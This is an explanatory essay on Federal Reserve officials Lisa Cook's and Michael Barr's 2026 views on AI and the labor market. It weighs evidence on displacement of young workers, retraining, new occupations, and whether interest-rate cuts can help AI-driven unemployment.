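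Cook also said in February 2026 that the transition to AI might raise inequality, "such that well-off consumers receive a larger share of income", and that this could lower the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. She didn't explain why, but the reason is presumably that richer people save more of each extra dollar. If $100 billion of income moved from households that spend 95 cents of each extra dollar to households that spend 60 cents, total spending would fall by $35 billion.

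Cook's earlier optimism depended on people spending their higher incomes, so the case for it is weaker if most of the new income goes to people who save much of it.

In a speech at Yale on November 12, 2026, Barr said the country should prepare for "serious short-term disruptions" in the job market, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He did not predict them, and said AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. His main concern was who owns the technology. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become cheap and widely available, as the internet did, and small businesses could use it to grow. If a few companies dominate, more of the gains will go to their owners and managers.

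Barr pointed out that labor's share of national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between about 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. He said part of the fall comes from how the share is measured, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for that, according to IANS's *US* (2026). The decline began long before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused most of it, but it shows that higher productivity need not bring higher pay. If AI raised national income by 10 percent while labor's share fell from 52.8 to 48 percent, workers as a whole would earn no more than before.

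Cook and Barr agree on most things, including that the outcome depends on choices and that the Fed has few tools to influence it, but they differ in emphasis. Cook's three questions are about the job, and her calculation about demand works best if savings from AI reach customers as lower prices. Barr asks whether customers will get those savings. A dominant AI supplier could raise its fees until it had taken much of the saving. Prices would then hardly fall, and the extra demand for labor would not appear. Cook touched on this in October 2024, when she said that the advantages of established firms deserved attention for their effect on competition, but she did not connect it to wages. Barr also names workers' bargaining power as an influence on who benefits, which Cook says little about in her speeches on AI.

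### Moving to other work

How workers fare when their jobs shrink depends a lot on whether they can do other work. Cook thought that having several different skills would help, in addition to the broad skills she mentioned in Toronto, such as critical thinking and project management. This is sensible, but it is hard to tell in advance which skills are broad. Programming looked like a broad skill in 2023, when employers in almost every industry wanted it. AI can also now do many of the tasks that make up project management, such as writing plans and chasing progress.

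Cook puts more trust in employers. Workers whom a firm retrains for a new role avoid unemployment and can keep using what they know about the business. As evidence that firms were doing this, Cook cited a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Very few firms that had adopted AI had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months, and many planned to retrain workers. The survey covered only New York and northern New Jersey, but one in Texas had similar results.

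When the New York Fed repeated the survey in 2025, the share of service firms using AI had risen from 25 to 40 percent. Only 1 percent of those using it reported recent layoffs because of it, down from 10 percent a year earlier. Barr drew on the survey in November 2025 and noted that some firms had slowed hiring because of AI, according to Orrick's *Fed's Barr discusses AI adoption by banks and its risks*. If a firm retrains its staff and stops recruiting, a survey about layoffs misses the harm to the people it would otherwise have hired.

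The retraining in these surveys is also narrower than the kind Cook has in mind for displaced workers. The firms planned to teach people to use AI, mostly in the jobs they already had, which does little for workers who are losing their jobs.

At Ohio State, Cook suggested that some of those workers could become expert in the parts of their job that AI does badly. She said many others may need to train for an occupation less exposed to AI, as manufacturing workers have done over the past fifty years. Specializing is risky because the parts that AI does badly keep changing, as they have for doctors. Retraining usually means starting again near the bottom, and if many people choose the same safe occupation, they will push down its wages.

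Retraining works better than its critics allow, but not well enough to rely on. In the 2010s, the Labor Department ran a large randomized study of the main federal training program. Offering laid-off workers and other adults money for training, on top of advice and job-search help, made little difference to their earnings over the next two and a half years. The economist Benjamin Hyman found better results for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Some government investigators approve more applications for aid than others, so whether a worker got training and income support depended partly on luck. Hyman used this to compare similar workers who did and did not get the aid. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year than the others.

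Programs that train people for particular jobs with local employers have done best. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found earnings 14 to 39 percent higher in the year after training. The programs mostly served low-income workers and screened applicants first, so a laid-off 50-year-old accountant might not do as well. They also trained people for jobs that employers were trying to fill at the time. If AI changes which jobs those are every couple of years, employers may no longer be hiring for a job by the time someone finishes a two-year course for it.

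Cook advised the students at Ohio State to experiment with AI and learn what it can and can't do, so that they could help future employers reorganize their work around it. This is good advice for any one student while many applicants don't know the tools, but it gives less of an advantage when everyone follows it. Barr doubts that AI skills will be enough, and puts as much weight on judgment, curiosity and the liberal arts. Neither can say which skills will still earn higher pay in ten years, and in 2023 Cook left open what students should study.

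## Whether job losses will come before job gains

On February 4, 2026, Cook told the Economic Club of Miami that "job destruction may precede job creation". She expected AI to lead to new products, businesses and jobs, but thought unemployment might rise before they arrived. Three weeks later, in Washington, she added that labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, may fall as well.

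Participation matters because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could understate displacement. Suppose that two people lose their jobs in a labor force of 100 that already has four unemployed. If both keep looking, the unemployment rate rises to 6 percent. If one stops looking, it rises to only about 5 percent, although just as many people are out of work.

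In Washington, Cook said "we appear to be approaching the most significant reorganization of work in generations", and that there was evidence the transition had begun, though not yet in national totals. By May she had changed this to "could be approaching", and she said there was no conclusive evidence that job losses were coming before gains. In September she saw limited evidence of widespread disruption, as Irwin reported. She said in the same speech that unemployment had been trending down and the labor market was roughly balanced and improving.

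Cook discussed the order of job losses and gains again in Santiago on November 20, according to a summary in a Chinese financial newspaper, 证券时报's *美联储加息，又传新消息* (2026). She thought history made permanent mass unemployment unlikely, but that jobs might still disappear before new ones appeared.

Over the year Cook became less sure that the change was close, but she still expected job losses to come before job gains. Her claim is hard to disprove because she has given no date for the losses and no estimate of their size, but part of it can be tested. If she is right, employment should fall first in the occupations where AI is most capable, and the people affected should spend longer out of work because other employers are not yet hiring them.

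### Why losses might come first

Cook says little about why job losses would come before job gains. The most likely reason is that an employer can stop hiring in a day, while a new line of business needs a product, customers and trained staff. According to ArcaMax, she said in the panel discussion after her Washington speech that AI's impact might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics. If most of the new jobs depend on productivity gains and the cuts do not, the losses could come years before the new jobs.

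However, some job gains have come early. By May, companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data center plans, and by November more than $2 trillion, with only a small part built. Cook noted in May that wages in specialty construction trades had picked up notably. So some electricians are gaining from AI before most office workers have lost anything. This doesn't help displaced coders who lack construction skills, and the work will shrink when the building stops. But it adds to total employment now, and could hide losses elsewhere.

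### Coders and interpreters

The first sign Cook gave that the transition had begun was weaker demand for labor in certain occupations, "most notably for coders". Bessen calculated that the number of software developers was at a record high that same month, so "weaker demand" must mean slower growth and less hiring of juniors, both of which have happened.

AI can't have started the decline in software vacancies. Vacancies on the job site Indeed began to fall steeply in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and the Fed had just started raising interest rates. AI may still help explain why vacancies stayed low for so long afterwards.

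In November Cook added simultaneous interpreters, according to 证券时报. They are a simpler case than coders because AI can do their central task and the pandemic produced no comparable hiring boom. They also show how displacement could occur without appearing in the national figures. The United States has fewer than 100,000 interpreters and translators in a labor force of about 170 million. If they all lost their jobs and looked for new ones, the unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

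### Graduates and other young workers

Her second sign was that unemployment among recent college graduates had risen while some employers were using AI for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. That timing doesn't show that one caused the other. Recent graduates' unemployment rate had overtaken the rate for all workers before ChatGPT existed, reversing a long-standing pattern.

Cook's speeches contain another explanation. In Miami she pointed out that youth unemployment tends to rise and fall with the economy more than overall unemployment does, and that employers' demand for labor had eased. In May she said uncertainty might be one reason for the "low-hire environment". When firms hire and fire few people, workers mostly keep their jobs, but people looking for a first job struggle to find one. Graduates would have had a few bad years in such a market even without AI.

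Separating the two explanations requires comparing young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 paper that uses records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure, using the measure from Eloundou and colleagues, and followed employment by age group starting before ChatGPT's release. Their main estimate compares employment changes in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which rules out anything that affects a firm's whole staff equally, such as a bad year for sales.

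In the first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed. In the August 2026 update, the shortfall was 19 percent. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall in the 2025 data. The decline was concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while young workers' employment held up where people used it to augment their own work. This matches the distinction in Cook's second question, whether AI complements or replaces the worker.

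The 19 percent gap measures displacement and reallocation together, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. Suppose that exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young workers, and ten who would once have become programmers become nurses instead. The totals are now 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, and nobody is unemployed. The title of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' update begins with "No Widespread Displacement", so they don't read the gap as mass job loss either.

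The gap may have causes other than AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit technology firms hardest. From 2022, a change in tax law made American companies spread their deductions for software development over five years, which raised the cost of employing developers. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't fully remove these effects, because a company under pressure may cut its junior programmers and keep its junior sales staff. But the 2025 paper found much the same pattern after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, which suggests that these effects don't explain the whole gap.

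Later events also weigh against the rival explanations. Congress reversed the tax change for domestic research in July 2025, and the Fed cut interest rates three times that year. If the tax change or high interest rates had been the main cause, the gap should have begun to close, perhaps with a delay, but it widened. AI is therefore probably part of the reason young people are struggling in exposed occupations, though how large a part is still unclear.

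### Studies that find little effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. For their 2025 paper, "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", they surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but the estimates rule out an average effect on their earnings or hours larger than 1 percent in either direction. The data end in 2024, before agents could do long pieces of work, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about the AI that employers can buy now.

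In October 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, measured how quickly the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. They compared that pace with similar periods after office computers and the internet arrived. This was a closer test of Cook's "most significant reorganization of work in generations". The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early internet years, and the speed-up had begun before ChatGPT. A reorganization on the scale Cook described would have to be much faster.

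These results are compatible with the payroll study because people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. A large change for them can have almost no effect on the average worker or the overall mix of occupations. Cook's view that the transition may have started but does not show in aggregate data is consistent with all three.

### How far firms have got

In May, Cook said that many businesses had adopted AI without yet changing how they organize work. She cited the Small Business Credit Survey, which the regional Federal Reserve Banks run each year among firms with fewer than 500 employees. In the 2025 survey, the vast majority said AI had not changed their labor costs.

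The survey is weaker evidence against job losses than it seems. Like the New York Fed's survey about layoffs, it doesn't count people firms would have hired if not for AI. Small firms are also less likely than large ones to have the specialist staff whose work AI does best. And many of the businesses Cook talks to expect AI to change their practices fundamentally later.

The Census Bureau's survey of businesses also suggests that most of the change is still to come. The share of firms using AI rose from the 5.5 percent Cook cited in 2024 to nearly 10 percent in the late summer of 2025. It was about 18 percent around the start of 2026, partly because the Bureau had begun asking about use in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. About four firms in five still did not use AI, but large firms adopt it more often, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is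 higher than the share of firms that do.

*The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the Fed's October Beige Book, which collects accounts from businesses around the country, found AI starting to cause job losses in five of the Fed's twelve districts. The number of districts doesn't show how many jobs were lost, and one employer's account can be enough to include a district. But such reports can pick up a change early. In May, Cook described work by Fed staff who studied decades of Beige Books and found that their tone helps predict recessions, even after accounting for the usual statistics.

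### How quickly new jobs appear

Cook's confidence that new jobs will come rests partly on a figure she gave in Washington, that "60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940". She cited "New Frontiers", a 2024 paper by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. The paper's figure is a share of workers, not of occupations. "New Frontiers" used the Census Bureau's index of job titles, to which the Bureau adds new titles each decade, to estimate that about 60 percent of people working in 2018 were in specialties added since 1940.

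The two statements can differ widely. If the only new occupation out of ten employs 60 percent of workers, then 60 percent of employment is in new occupations, but only 10 percent of occupations are new. The titles in the index are also narrow, as Cook's examples of airplane designer and cybersecurity analyst show, and a person with a new title may be doing a specialized version of an old job. The correct figure is more useful for her purpose, since workers need employment and a long list of new titles might employ hardly anyone.

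The 60 percent figure is less reassuring about timing. Spread over 78 years, it averages about 0.8 percentage points a year. In today's workforce, that would be roughly 1.2 million jobs a year in specialties that did not exist at the start of the period. This is only a rough estimate, because the new specialties did not grow at an even pace. But if AI eliminated three million jobs a year, new work would have to appear more than twice as fast as it did then to keep up.

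Autor and colleagues also found that innovations that help workers produce more lead to new kinds of work, while those that automate tasks slow its appearance. Automation's harm to demand for labor has grown over the past four decades, but the benefit from innovations that help workers has not. This history supports Cook's view that new jobs eventually come, but not the assumption that they will come in time.

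### Why rate cuts might not help

When unemployment rises, the Fed normally cuts interest rates. Borrowing gets cheaper, households and firms spend more, and employers hire people to meet the extra demand. This works when there is slack, meaning unused labor that stronger spending could put to work without raising inflation. In Washington, Cook argued that unemployment caused by AI might not be slack.

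In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 96 have jobs and each produces one unit. AI then raises output per worker by 3 percent and displaces two coders. The 94 people still working produce 96.8 units, up from 96, so there is no shortage of spending even though unemployment has risen from 4 to 6 percent. The firms that are hiring want electricians and nurses, and the coders can't do those jobs yet. If the Fed now cuts rates, those firms get more orders but no more suitable applicants. They bid up the pay of electricians and nurses who already have jobs and raise their prices, while the coders remain unemployed.

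Cook's argument that policymakers would face a tradeoff between unemployment and inflation depends on AI raising productivity while people are losing their jobs. That fits poorly with her remark that the productivity gains may take five to ten years to show in the statistics. If employers cut staff because of what they expect AI to do later, output will not be rising to make up for the lost jobs. For now, spending on data centers is helping to keep demand strong. If the investment boom ends, the economy could be left with both displaced workers and weak demand.

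### When displaced workers spend less

Another objection applies even if productivity rises. Displaced workers are customers of other firms. If employers keep the saved wages as profit, total spending falls, because shareholders tend to save more of the money than the workers would have. Restaurants and shops then lay off staff who have the right skills for the jobs they just lost. These workers are slack in the labor market, and a rate cut could help them get rehired. If employers instead pass on the savings as lower prices, customers can spend the money elsewhere, and the shortfall may disappear.

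Veronica Guerrieri and colleagues worked out a version of this in 2022, with the pandemic in mind, and showed that when some industries stop employing people, total demand can fall by more than supply does. Fear could make the drop in demand worse, since people who still have jobs may save more in case they lose them. In Miami, Cook named worry about AI and jobs as one of four reasons for low consumer sentiment, but concluded that the low sentiment was not a sign of slack that interest rates could address. She was probably right at the time, because consumer spending was still strong, but she might not be if the worry began to affect what people buy.

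A rise in unemployment can include both coders whom a rate cut can't help and waiters whom it can. Inflation, pay and vacancies can help economists judge which group is larger. If demand for workers is weak overall, vacancies fall and pay growth slows in most occupations. If unemployed workers lack the skills employers need, unemployment rises while other employers still can't fill their vacancies.

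Cook allows for both cases. In May she said she "would be prepared to adjust my policy stance downward should the labor market deteriorate", which means cutting rates. Given her February argument, whether she would cut has to depend on why the labor market is deteriorating, and she hasn't said how she would decide.

In the autumn of 2026 Cook's concern was inflation. It was 3.4 percent in August, well above the Fed's 2 percent goal, and in September she joined a unanimous vote to raise rates (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*). When the Fed held its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent on October 28, she dissented in favor of another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). She had said in September that she wanted to bring inflation down "while preserving the strength in the labor market". With unemployment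 falling, that was a reasonable aim. But higher rates reduce hiring everywhere, including at the firms that displaced workers would move to. If displacement speeds up after a series of rate increases, those workers will be looking for jobs in a weaker market.

### Preparing before the evidence is clear

Not everyone at the Fed expects displacement on a large scale. On the day of Cook's Washington speech, Governor Christopher Waller was asked about a report by Citrini Research, a small firm whose warnings about AI had shaken the stock market the day before. Waller thought the report exaggerated the threat to jobs. He called AI "a tool" that would not replace human beings, according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). Cook doesn't expect AI to replace people in general either, so the two disagree less than this suggests. But a tool could still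 reduce the number of people who have work, as the tractor did on farms.

Michael Barr's view is closer to Cook's. On September 29, the day after her speech in Oakland, he said AI had not yet materially affected the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare anyway, according to *Barr* (Campbell, 2026).

Cook's preference for education and workforce policy is also a reason to prepare. She thinks such policies can address the problem "in a more targeted way". A government can offer a laid-off interpreter a training place, whereas a lower interest rate helps her only if it leads someone to hire interpreters. But training takes longer to arrange. The Fed can change its rate at any scheduled meeting, while a training program needs a budget, teachers and employers willing to take people on, and even good programs have a mixed record. If job losses do come first, and a government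 waits for them to show in the unemployment rate, its courses will open after many of the displaced workers have given up looking for work.
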